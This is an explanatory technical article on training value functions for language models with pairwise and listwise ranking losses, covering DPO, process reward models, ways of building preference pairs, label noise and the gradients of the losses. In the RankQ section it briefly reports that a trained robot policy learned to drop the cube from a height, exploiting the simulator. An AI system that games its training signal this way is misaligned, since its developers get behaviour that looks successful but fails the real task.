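# Value discrimination losses: training a value function to rank preferred over dispreferred continuations

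## What a value function of partial text is, and why it can be trained by ranking

In reinforcement learning, where a machine learning system improves by trial and reward, a value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a piece of unfinished text, and its value is the average reward the text will earn once the model completes it. Developers usually train a value function to match numerical targets. A value discrimination loss instead uses pairs of continuations of the same text, one preferred and one dispreferred. The loss, which training reduces, falls as the value function scores the preferred continuation further above the other.

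"Value" here means expected reward, not moral values, though related papers use both senses. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), for instance, studies the "value preferences" of language models, meaning which of 301 listed values a model favours, judged by the order in which it presents its arguments.

### The basic quantities

In reinforcement learning terms, a model that writes text is a policy. It starts from a prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and adds a continuation, which can be a single token (a word or a piece of one), a reasoning step or a longer passage. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe this token by token in *From r to Q*. The state is the list of all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the new state. The same state and action always lead to the same new state, whereas a robot can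 make the same movement twice and end up in two different places. The reward often arrives only at the end, for instance 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on learning from human feedback, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards discounted if one wishes, and the value as the expected return. With a single reward $R$ at the end and no discounting, the definitions become short. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $s$ for the prefix and $a$ for a continuation:

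$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi \text{ completes } s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s + a)$$

$V$ is the value of a prefix, and the Q-value, $Q$, is the value of taking a particular continuation from it. No reward is given between the original prefix and the extended one, so $Q$ equals the value of the extended prefix, and one function can compute both. The advantage of a continuation, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same prefix.

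Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The prefix is the question followed by one correct line of work, "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5." Step A notes that 6 numbers, the multiples of 15, are on both lists. Step B adds the two counts and gets 53. If the policy reaches the right answer, 47, in 80% of its completions from A and 30% of its completions from B, the Q-values are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. Some completions from B are correct because they go on to subtract the 6 numbers that were counted twice.

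The value of the prefix depends on how often the policy takes each step. If it takes A and B equally often and never does anything else, the value is 0.55, and the advantages are +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. If it takes B nine times in ten, the value drops to 0.35, A's advantage rises to +0.45 and B's is −0.05. The Q-values are the same in both cases, but they would change if a different policy continued the text after the step, since a stronger model might recover from B almost every time.

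### Reward, value and probability

Three scores for a piece of text are easy to confuse. A reward model scores a finished answer. For example, one that checks results gives 1 to a solution ending in 47 and 0 to a solution ending in 53. A value function scores an unfinished answer, such as the prefix with step B attached, whose value is 0.3. The policy's probability measures how likely the policy is to write a continuation, and it can be high for a bad one. The policy might well write step B nine times in ten because adding two counts is a common next step.

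The line between reward and value is blurry for process reward models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that shares its title with Lambert's chapter, defines an "outcome reward model" as a reward on the final sequence and a "process reward model" as a reward on partial sequences. It adds that the latter is related to a value function and typically harder to learn. A step's reward and value can still differ. A grader who checks each step for errors could pass step B, because 33 and 20 do sum to 53, even though the step's value is low. What a process reward model estimates depends far more on its training data and loss than on its name, and in practice many of these models learn something close to a Q-value. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) does this explicitly, with a loss designed to approximate the Q-values of intermediate steps.

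The separation between probability and value also needs a qualification. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then turns the logits into probabilities. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about policies that maximise reward while keeping some randomness, namely that the best such policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

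where $\beta$ sets how much randomness remains. This has the same form as the usual conversion of logits into probabilities. It follows that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-values for *some* reward function. That might seem to abolish the distinction, but the reward function in question is whichever one makes the equation hold, and it need not be smooth or well-behaved. For a model that writes B nine times in ten, it is a reward function that gives B the higher Q-value. Logits become useful as values only after some training has tied that hidden reward function to the outcome people want.

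### Fitting numbers and ranking pairs

The usual way to train a value function is to add a value head to the language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the head as a small layer that multiplies the network's internal representation of the text by a vector of weights and adds a constant. This produces a single number, whereas the ordinary output layer produces one score per vocabulary token. The training loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual return.

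The procedure does not require anyone to know the 80% in advance. Let the policy complete the solution many times from step A. Each completion, or rollout, ends in a 1 or a 0. If the head outputs $v$, the expected squared error is

$$0.8\,(1-v)^2 + 0.2\,v^2$$

and this is smallest at $v = 0.8$. The ones and zeros pull the output to their average. Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, has its minimum at the same place. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests both of these losses, and a ranking loss beside them, on the same kind of model.

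Ranking drops the numerical target. Take the two continuations, call the preferred one $a_w$ and the dispreferred one $a_l$, and compute

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(V(s + a_w) - V(s + a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the head gives A and B equal scores, the loss is about 0.69. It is 0.47 if A scores half a point higher than B, and 0.97 if A scores half a point lower. Scores of 5.8 and 5.3 produce the same loss as 0.8 and 0.3, so the comparison does not determine a constant added to both scores. A common variant is the margin loss, $\max(0,\, m - [V(s+a_w) - V(s+a_l)])$, which is zero once the gap reaches a chosen margin $m$. With a margin of 0.4, a pair scored 0.8 and 0.3 contributes nothing further to training.

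*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, in its summary of output heads, lists squared error as the loss for the value head and pairwise ranking as the loss for the reward head. Each head outputs one number, so the architecture allows either loss for either head. A value discrimination loss applies the ranking loss usually used for reward models to unfinished text.

One reason to train a value function without target values is that many of its uses involve choosing between candidates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a model choosing the better of two steps must rank them correctly but need not separate them by any particular amount. Squared error and cross-entropy treat the two steps independently, so neither loss acts on the difference between their values, which decides the choice.

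Ranking also suits the way researchers collect human judgements. *SLiC-HF* (2023), a method for training summarisers on human preferences, points out that they collect these in pairs because pairs are more reliable, and that converting them into single scores adds noise. This argument only partly applies to unfinished text, because the same paper says that judging a text from its prefix is intuitively very difficult for human raters. Preferences between half-written solutions therefore tend to need another source.

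*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a reward predictor on images, argues more theoretically that the order of rewards matters more than their scale, which is generally arbitrary. It adds that a pairwise loss makes it possible to mix tasks with different reward scales, to use plain success-or-failure labels, or to use the order of frames in a demonstration. The supporting theorem is somewhat narrower than this conclusion. It shows that the best policy stays the same when all rewards are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, but it does not cover every change that preserves order. Order is enough for picking the single best next step, but not for averaging over what a policy might do next. Suppose a third step, C, has a Q-value of 0.5. An even chance of A or B is worth 0.55, which is more than C. Scores of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for B keep the same order,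 but the even chance then averages 0.35, which is less than C.

### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

The logistic form of the ranking loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assigns every item a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

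A score difference of 0.5 thus means a 62% chance that the judge prefers item 1, not a 62% chance that the text itself ends well. Choosing the scores that make the observed preferences most probable is the same as minimising $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over the pairs.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, applies the same model to the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the standard goal of training on human feedback: maximise the reward $r$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this stage. The best policy $\pi$ for that goal has a known formula, and solving the formula for the reward gives two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability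 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other is an extra term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels in the difference between two answers to one prompt, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to dispreferred ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It also doesn't produce a separate value function that the developer could use to score a partial answer.

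### From whole answers to unfinished text

Pairwise losses on complete texts predate today's chat models. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) fitted a Bradley-Terry scorer to preferences between whole translations, following 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) attached a value head to the final token of a sequence and trained it on pairs of good and bad sequences with the loss $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$, which is the logistic ranking loss written another way. The head scored finished text, so it worked as a reward model despite its name. They tested whether this training beats imitation, meaning ordinary training on the good sequences only, in models of up to 52 billion parameters.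 Ranking did clearly better where quality lay on a scale, as with summaries that human workers had compared. There was little difference on tasks with right or wrong answers. In one of these tests, the team generated 100 candidate programs for each of a set of Python functions and sorted them twice, by average log-probability under the imitation-trained model and by the ranking-trained model's score. Both orderings were about equally good at putting a working program on top.

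That result matters for mathematics, where a final answer is also right or wrong. Askell and colleagues remark that for such tasks it would be more natural to predict whether each example is correct. This objection is somewhat weaker for unfinished text. Steps A and B each lead to a right answer some of the time, so their Q-values of 0.8 and 0.3 lie on a scale even though the final reward is binary. The 2021 comparisons scored whole sequences, so they don't show whether this is enough to restore the advantage of ranking.

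Later work compared individual steps within a text instead of whole texts. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) objected that DPO discards the value function and that a preference between two full solutions does not show which step went wrong. They used a tree search that branches at several prefixes and passes the final results back to earlier steps. This gave them partial solutions with two different next steps and a Q-value for each, and they treated the step with the larger Q-value as preferred. They added a value head to the policy and trained it on these pairs with a margin loss, while also training the policy.

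"Value discrimination loss" describes this family of methods but is not an established name. Chen and colleagues use the term "margin loss for value preference learning". *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* has a "comparative loss", which *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* adopts as the "Q-value rankings loss", and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* has a "step-contrastive loss". These losses differ in what they compare. Chen and colleagues' margin loss and the step-contrastive loss compare two next steps from the same prefix, as with A and B. The Q-value rankings loss compares correct with incorrect steps along a single solution, so the two texts it scores differ in length and one contains the other.

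## How preferred and dispreferred pairs are made

The label that marks one continuation of a pair as preferred can come from a human rater, a tree search, a batch of rollouts, or how the developer produced the worse continuation. These sources differ greatly in cost and in how often their labels are wrong.

### Why both continuations should share a prefix

In the counting problem, the policy reaches the right answer in 80% of its completions from step A and 30% from step B. On a much harder problem, even the best next step might succeed only 10% of the time. A pair that ranks step B above that step is correctly labelled, but a value function could get it right just by recognising the harder problem. If the training set contains many such pairs, the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn which prompts are difficult, which doesn't help a model choose between two continuations of the same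 prompt.

A shared prefix removes this shortcut because the prefix's own contribution to the two scores cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. The value function can then lower the loss only by using differences between the continuations.

### Human comparisons of whole answers

In the most familiar kind of preference data, a rater reads two complete answers to one prompt and picks the better one. A developer can turn each comparison into a pair of unfinished texts by cutting both answers off, for example after 50 tokens, and keeping the rater's label. This requires no further rating, and it works for tasks such as summarising or giving advice, where no program can check the result.

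The rater also judged the endings, so the label can be wrong for the shortened answers. Suppose the rejected answer to the counting problem takes step A but makes an error in the final subtraction, while the chosen answer takes step B and corrects the double counting two lines later. If the developer cuts both answers right after these steps, the label ranks B above A, although A is far more likely to lead to the right answer. If the two answers open with the same words, cutting them early enough leaves two identical texts, which makes the label meaningless. Independently written answers usually diverge quickly, though, so they share little beyond the prompt, and a late cut compares two different lines of work rather than two next steps.

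Raters could judge the fragments directly, but *SLiC-HF* points out that people find it hard to judge a text from its prefix. When a value function is trained on truncated answers, the quantity it estimates also depends on who wrote the rest of those answers.

### Sibling steps in a search tree

Chen and colleagues obtained their step-level preferences with tree search, which automatically produces continuations that share a prefix. Each step receives the average result of the completions that went through it, and among steps with the same parent, the one with the higher average is preferred. Nobody has to read the steps, but a program must be able to check the final answers.

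Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, applied the idea to systems in which several language models, called agents, work on a problem in turn. For mathematics, a Reader extracts the key facts, a Planner proposes a plan, a Solver carries it out and a Verifier checks the result. A continuation is one agent's whole message. The value function, MASPRM, scores the conversation so far. To make its training data, the team ran 40 simulations per problem, with at most three alternative messages at each point. Each simulation ran to a final answer, which was scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong.

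Yazdani and colleagues use only some of the possible pairs of siblings with different averages. At each prefix they first compare the messages in a normalised form and remove duplicates, because reformatted copies of a message could receive different averages by chance, and the loss would treat the difference as a preference. They then rank the remaining messages, take up to four from the top and up to four from the bottom without overlap, and pair each top message with each bottom message that has a lower average. Each problem's tree contributes at most eight pairs. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, supplied 7,100 training problems and therefore at most 56,800 pairs.

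Each prefix has only three messages, so the limit of four and four never applies, and splitting three siblings into two groups gives at most two pairs. The cap of eight matters more because a tree with four turns and three branches at each turn can have up to 40 prefixes that yield pairs. The cap keeps problems with very mixed results from dominating the training set.

The labels become less reliable further down the tree. If 40 simulations spread evenly over three branches at each turn, the average for a first message is based on about 13 results, for a second message on four or five, and for a third on one or two. No average is needed for the last message because its answer is either right or wrong. Even averages based on so few results are slow to produce. GSM8K requires up to 480 agent messages per problem, or 60 for each of the eight pairs. On the team's hardware, an agent took about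 19 seconds to write a message, whereas the finished value function scored one in 0.16 seconds.

Yazdani and colleagues also trained a regression head on the backed-up averages from the same searches. They used each head to guide a smaller search, with ten simulations and 1.5-billion-parameter agents, and counted how often the system's first-choice answer was right. They tested on GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and logical reading comprehension (LogiQA).

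| Test set | 1.5B scorer, pairwise | 1.5B scorer, regression | 7B scorer, pairwise | 7B scorer, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.8% | 65.5% | 82.9% | 73.3% |
| MATH | 47.3% | 44.1% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 67.6% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| LogiQA | 42.2% | 41.9% | 45.5% | 44.4% |

The pairwise head did better than the regression head in all eight comparisons, but two of the differences are only 0.3 points, less than the variation between random seeds. The training examples also differed, with the pairwise head trained on selected siblings and the regression head on complete paths through the tree with a target at every step. Some of the 9.6-point gap on GSM8K may therefore come from the choice of training examples rather than the loss.

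The team chose ranking because a search uses the scorer to order candidates. Their tree search also averages the scores as it passes them back, and averaging requires more than the correct order, as step C showed. The pairwise head still performed better, possibly because its output is limited to the same range as the rewards, −1 to 1, so its scores cannot drift to an arbitrary scale.

Sibling pairs also leave some comparisons untrained. Another of the team's search methods keeps three unfinished conversations, extends each five times and selects the best three of the fifteen results. These often have different parents, and messages with different parents never appear together in a training pair. Accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 73.4% to 77.5% when the system kept three conversations instead of one. That is weak evidence that the scores are comparable across prefixes, because accuracy rose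 by a similar amount, from 55.0% to 60.3%, when the system used the agents' own probabilities for ranking.

The benefit of scoring unfinished conversations depends on the task. In the ten-simulation search, MASPRM beat a scorer of the same size that scores only finished answers, by 2.0 to 3.0 points for the smaller models and 4.1 to 14.5 for the larger ones. When comparing five finished answers, the smaller MASPRM matched that scorer on one test set and was up to 1.2 points behind on the others.

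### Candidates valued by sampled rollouts

A developer can also do without a tree: sample a few candidates from one prefix, complete each of them a fixed number of times and compare the success rates. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEPAL*, do this for written feedback. Their system has three teams, each with an Actor that answers a question and a Critic that comments on the answer so that the Actor can revise it. (This Critic is a model that writes text, not a value function.)

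For a given question and draft answer, the training procedure generates an ordinary comment, a comment steered towards the correct answer and a comment steered towards a wrong one. The Actor writes ten revisions in response to each comment, and the comment's value is the share of those revisions that are correct. If the comment steered towards the correct answer has a value at least 0.6 higher than the ordinary comment, the two become a pair, with the steered comment preferred. Otherwise, the procedure pairs the ordinary comment with the one steered towards a wrong answer, provided the ordinary comment's value is at least 0.6 higher. If neither gap is large enough, the draft yields no pair. A similar procedure with the same threshold then produces pairs for the Actor.

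If the correctly steered comment does worse in rollouts than the ordinary one, the procedure discards the pair instead of reversing it. This prevents some wrong labels, but it also means that the preferred and dispreferred comments always come from different instructions, so a model might learn to recognise which instructions produced a comment instead of judging its quality. A steered comment could also earn a high value by giving away the answer, which the Critic does not have at test time.

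The threshold is strict enough that, from 1,531 exam questions, the teams built on the small model Phi-4-mini kept only 276 to 533 Critic pairs each. Ren and colleagues use the pairs to train the models by DPO, without training a value head, so their results are only indirect evidence about value functions. The benefit from the pairs was small. On average over five base models and five sets of questions, feedback from an untrained Critic raised accuracy by 3.40 points. Training the Critic on its pairs added 0.57 points, and training the Actor added 0.01. Each setting had only one run.

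### Good actions against perturbed ones

*RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) makes pairs for robot control, where an action is a list of numbers that determines a movement. It pairs actions that worked with deliberately worsened versions of them, so it needs no raters or extra rollouts. The method requires a success-or-failure label for each recorded attempt, but no preference labels.

For every action in a successful attempt, Choi and Xu construct four alternatives: the action with a little random noise, the action with twice that noise, a random action, and an action the robot took in an unrelated situation. The critic must score the original above all four, the slightly noisy action above the noisier one, and the noisier one above the random one. An action from a failed attempt only has to score above a random action, because Choi and Xu see no meaningful way to rank failures more finely. The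 actions in each comparison are scored in the same situation, which corresponds to the shared prefix. Choi and Xu add these ranking terms to an ordinary regression loss, so the critic still learns from real rewards and can correct wrong orderings.

In simulation, RankQ started with a pretrained robot model and 200 of the model's own attempts, then used up to 800 more. Success at putting a carrot on a plate rose from 73.5% to 93.0%, at stacking cubes from 24.0% to 94.0%, and at putting a spoon into a bowl from 20.5% to 80.0%. The best competing methods reached 83.5%, 29.7% and 39.3%, respectively. On seven standard benchmark settings, RankQ led clearly in the two large mazes and was roughly level with the strongest methods in the others.

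Choi and Xu also tried cube stacking on a real robot, with 72 trials per policy. The pretrained model succeeded in 43.1% of trials, and a RankQ policy from partway through training succeeded in 88.9%. The fully trained RankQ policy reached 84.7%, the same as Cal-QL, an established method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. The fully trained RankQ policy had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator but made the real cube bounce.

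The method assumes that an action close to a good one is, on average, better than a distant one. Choi and Xu note that this can fail where similar actions lead to very different behaviour. In text, for example, changing "33" to "34" in "There are 33 multiples of 3" alters one character but makes the count wrong, while a complete rewording may leave the step's value unchanged. A developer can still put a wrong number into a good step and be fairly sure the original is better, but cannot rank several corrupted versions by how much their text differs from the original.

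### Shortcuts, easy negatives and hard negatives

A dispreferred continuation, or negative, is easy if it is obviously wrong and hard if it looks plausible. Choi and Xu's tests suggest that the difference matters. In simulated cube stacking, comparisons with random actions were almost unnecessary, possibly because the pretrained robot model already avoids random movements. Performance collapsed without comparisons with actions from other situations. Such an action is a sensible movement at the wrong moment, so the critic can reject it only by taking the situation into account. On the standard benchmarks, however, leaving out these comparisons hurt performance at opening a door but made little difference to success on several other tasks.

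For text, a garbled sentence is an easy negative. The value function soon learns to reject it and learns little from it after that. Step B is a much harder negative because it is fluent and its arithmetic is correct, but its value is far below A's, so the label is reliable. Pairs like this are probably the most useful, and they show that a hard negative can be much lower in value than the preferred step.

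Any feature that correlates with the preference label can help lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to quality. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, a value function can rank pairs well by counting tokens. Truncating both answers to the same length removes the length cue, but not the headings or confident tone that may accompany it.

Length can affect labels even when they come from final results rather than a rater's taste. A long step may complete more of the work and leave fewer chances for a later mistake. Its higher success rate is then real, but a search guided by the scores may favour large steps as a result. A developer can check how often the longer continuation is the preferred one. If this happens in much more than half of the pairs, the developer can balance the data so that the shorter continuation is preferred equally often.

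### How often rollouts give the wrong label

Ten rollouts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Suppose one step succeeds 60% of the time and its sibling 50%. The observed rates differ by 0.1 on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.22$$

By a normal approximation, the order is then wrong about 33% of the time, counting each tie as half an error. The exact probabilities are 59% for the right order, 16% for a tie and 25% for the wrong order. For A and B, the standard deviation is 0.19 and the true difference is 0.5, so their order is wrong less than 1% of the time.

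Dropping ties removes some of the uncertainty, but it also removes information that a regression loss could use, since a tie suggests that two steps are about equally good. A gap threshold also drops every pair whose observed rates are too close. The table shows what remains if the developer prefers whichever step did better in ten rollouts.

| Smallest gap accepted | 60% against 50%: pairs kept | Wrong order among these | A against B: pairs kept | Wrong order among these |
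|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (drops only ties) | 84% | 30% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 19% | 90% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 7% | 41% | almost none |

A threshold of 0.6 removes most of the errors in the close comparison, but only because it rejects nearly all of that comparison's pairs. It also rejects 59% of the pairs of A and B, even though almost all of them were in the right order, because the true gap of 0.5 is below the threshold. A pair passes only if one step succeeds in at least six rollouts and the other in at most four, so problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves contribute almost no pairs. The threshold also rejects most pairs in which one step always works and the other works half the time.

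The alternative is to run more rollouts, but reducing the chance of misordering the 60% and 50% steps to 5% takes about 130 rollouts per step.

### Choosing where to spend more rollouts

*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj et al., 2026) looks for the places where an additional rollout would be most useful. It trains agents on long tasks, such as answering a question through many rounds of searching and reading, so each rollout takes a lot of compute. The agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the system can restart from those points. *FOCUS* trains its critic with squared error, not a ranking loss, but its rule for allocating rollouts could also help with labelling pairs.

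For each restart point, let $v$ be the critic's prediction, $N$ the number of rollouts observed so far and $\bar{G}$ their average result. With results of 0 or 1, FOCUS combines prediction and evidence into

$$\mu = \frac{\kappa v + N\bar{G}}{\kappa + N}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of rollouts that the critic's prediction counts for. Jiang and colleagues set it to 1. The rule then estimates the critic's squared error, including the remaining uncertainty about the true value:

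$$\hat{e}^2 = (v-\mu)^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+N+1}$$

The expected reduction in error from one more rollout is approximately

$$g = \frac{2\kappa^2\hat{e}^2 + (N-\kappa)\,\mu(1-\mu)}{(\kappa+N)^3}$$

FOCUS starts the next rollout at the point with the largest $g$ and recalculates $g$ when the result arrives. If the critic predicts 0.8, $g$ is 0.06 after one failed rollout, 0.01 after one successful rollout, and about 0.001 after ten rollouts with eight successes. The rule therefore favours points that have had few rollouts and where the critic seems to be wrong.

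To test the rule, Jiang and colleagues took fixed trees of partial runs and treated the average of 16 continuations as the true value. The critics initially gave either constant or random predictions. FOCUS reduced the error noticeably faster than random allocation, while allocation based only on the critic's raw error did poorly.

The effect on the trained agent was less clear. On DeonticBench, which asks models to apply laws and other rules to particular cases, accuracy was 56.5% with FOCUS, 55.9% with TRACE and 52.7% with random allocation. TRACE, which favours restart points likely to produce both successes and failures, did better than FOCUS on the airline cases and on the questions marked as hard. The small overall difference between the two is unsurprising, because FOCUS with $\kappa = 1$ and TRACE initially rank the restart points identically if they use the same predictions.

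FOCUS allocates rollouts to make each value accurate, but labeling a pair requires only the right order, so an allocation rule for pairs would need a different aim. After ten rollouts each, the success rate of step A is still uncertain by about 0.13, but A is almost certainly better than B. More rollouts from these two steps would improve a regression target but almost never change the label. Ordering the steps at 60% and 50% would take many more rollouts, and a developer could reasonably leave that pair out, since choosing the wrong step lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points.

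## What the ranking loss optimises

A value function trained on ranked pairs might score step A at 5.8 and step B at 3.6. Whether anyone can recover their success rates of 80% and 30% from these scores depends on the ranking loss and on how noisy the labels were.

### The losses and their gradients

Let $d = V(s+a_w) - V(s+a_l)$ be the score gap between the preferred and the dispreferred continuation. The logistic loss and its derivative are

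$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} = \log(1+e^{-d}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{log}}}{\partial d} = -\sigma(-d)$$

The derivative is close to −1 for a badly misordered pair, −0.5 for equal scores, and close to 0 for a correctly ordered pair with a wide gap. Because $d$ is the preferred score minus the dispreferred score, the loss pushes the preferred score up as strongly as it pushes the dispreferred score down.

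The margin loss, also called the hinge loss, pushes with constant force until the gap reaches the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, m-d), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}}{\partial d} = \begin{cases} -1 & d < m \\ 0 & d > m \end{cases}$$

A listwise loss handles a ranking of $K$ continuations at once. The usual one comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best continuation, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{V}$. If $V_1, \dots, V_K$ are the scores from best to worst, the loss is

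$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{V_j}}$$

and its derivative with respect to $V_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}}{\partial V_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{\min(i,\,K-1)} \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{V_j}} \;-\; \mathbb{1}[i<K]$$

The sum adds the probabilities of picking continuation $i$ in each round where it is still available. The last term subtracts 1 for the round where $i$ is the correct pick. The worst continuation has no such round, so nothing is subtracted for it. With two continuations, this reduces to the logistic loss.

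Suppose the value head scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, although A is preferred. The gap is −0.3, the logistic loss is about 0.85, and its derivative with respect to the gap is about −0.57. If the scores were free parameters and the learning rate were 0.1, one update would move A to 0.257 and B to 0.443, and the loss would fall to 0.79. A hinge loss with margin 0.5 starts at 0.8 and has derivative −1, so one update at the same learning rate would move A to 0.3 and B to 0.4. In a real network, the update changes weights that all texts share, so A and B may move by different amounts, and other scores move too.

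Adding step C, with a score of 0.4 and a correct rank between A and B, gives a Plackett-Luce loss of 2.02. The derivatives with respect to the scores are −0.72 for A, −0.18 for C and +0.90 for B, so training raises A's score quickly, raises C's slightly and lowers B's.

Adding 5 to every score leaves the gap between A and B at −0.3, so the pairwise losses and their derivatives stay the same. In the Plackett-Luce loss, a factor of $e^5$ appears in every numerator and denominator and cancels.

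### What the pairs leave undetermined

When both continuations in every pair share a prefix, adding any function $c(s)$ of the prefix to the scores leaves the loss unchanged. The offset can differ between prefixes, for example +5 for the counting problem and −3 for a geometry problem. A prefix has a single offset only if the comparisons connect all its continuations. If the data compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the two pairs can have different offsets.

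In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the same freedom by splitting a reward into a part that depends on the action and a part that depends only on the prompt. The prompt-only part affects neither Bradley-Terry preferences nor the best policy under the reward-minus-penalty objective behind DPO. They centre each score by subtracting the average score over the policy's continuations, which removes the offset and preserves every gap between continuations of the same prompt. If the gaps are in units of success probability, the centred score is the advantage. Pairs with a shared prefix can therefore reveal advantages, but not whether the prefix itself was promising.

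The offset can also differ between depths of the same solution. Comparisons at $s$ determine how A's score relates to B's, and comparisons at $s+A$ determine how the scores of the next steps after A relate to each other. The true value of A is the average value of the steps the policy takes next, but a pairwise loss has no term that enforces this, so A could score 1 while every continuation of A scores −4. Comparing scores across depths therefore relies on the network to generalise sensibly.

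### How label noise sets the size of a gap

The logistic loss does determine gaps, and its noisy labels are what make this possible. Let $q$ be the probability that a label prefers A to B. The expected loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - q$, which is zero at $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The best gap is thus the log-odds of the label.

Suppose the developer runs one rollout from each step, prefers the step whose rollout succeeded, and drops the pair if both succeed or both fail. A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The best gap is

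$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.06} = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 2.23$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of success after A minus the log-odds of success after B. The same cancellation works for any two success rates, so scoring each step by its log-odds of success plus the prefix's offset fits every pair. A developer who knows that A succeeds 80% of the time can then use the gap between the scores to work out that B succeeds 30% of the time.

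This relation no longer holds when each label uses more rollouts. If the developer prefers the step with more successes in ten rollouts, A wins about 267 times as often as B and the best gap grows to 5.59, because the label is more reliable even though the steps are the same. With these labels, the best gaps are 3.01 between A and C and 1.83 between C and B. These add up to 4.84 rather than 5.59, so no set of scores fits all three pairs and training produces a compromise.

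The table compares the best score gap under several losses, for A and B and for a closer pair of steps. The squared-difference loss, which Lee and colleagues study, fits the score gap to the difference between the two observed rewards.

| Loss and labels | 80% against 30% | 60% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, one rollout per step | 2.23 | 0.41 |
| Logistic, ten rollouts per step | 5.59 | 0.87 |
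| Logistic, labels always right | no limit | no limit |
| Hinge with margin 0.5, one or ten rollouts per step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared difference, any number of rollouts | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For a single pair with noisy labels, minimising the hinge loss always makes the learned value difference equal to the margin, however large or small the true difference is. The squared-difference loss recovers the difference in success rates, but it needs numerical rewards, not just preference labels.

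### Why some scores keep growing

The derivative of the logistic loss never reaches zero. It is −0.12 at a gap of 2, −0.0067 at a gap of 5 and −0.000045 at a gap of 10. If A is labelled better every time, widening the gap always lowers the loss. Likewise, if the network can order every pair in a dataset correctly, doubling all its scores reduces the loss on every pair. Training therefore keeps increasing the scores, but slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and developers usually stop long before the scores become extreme. The size of the scores then partly reflects how long the training ran. A hinge loss doesn't keep pushing scores apart in this way, because its derivative is zero beyond the margin.

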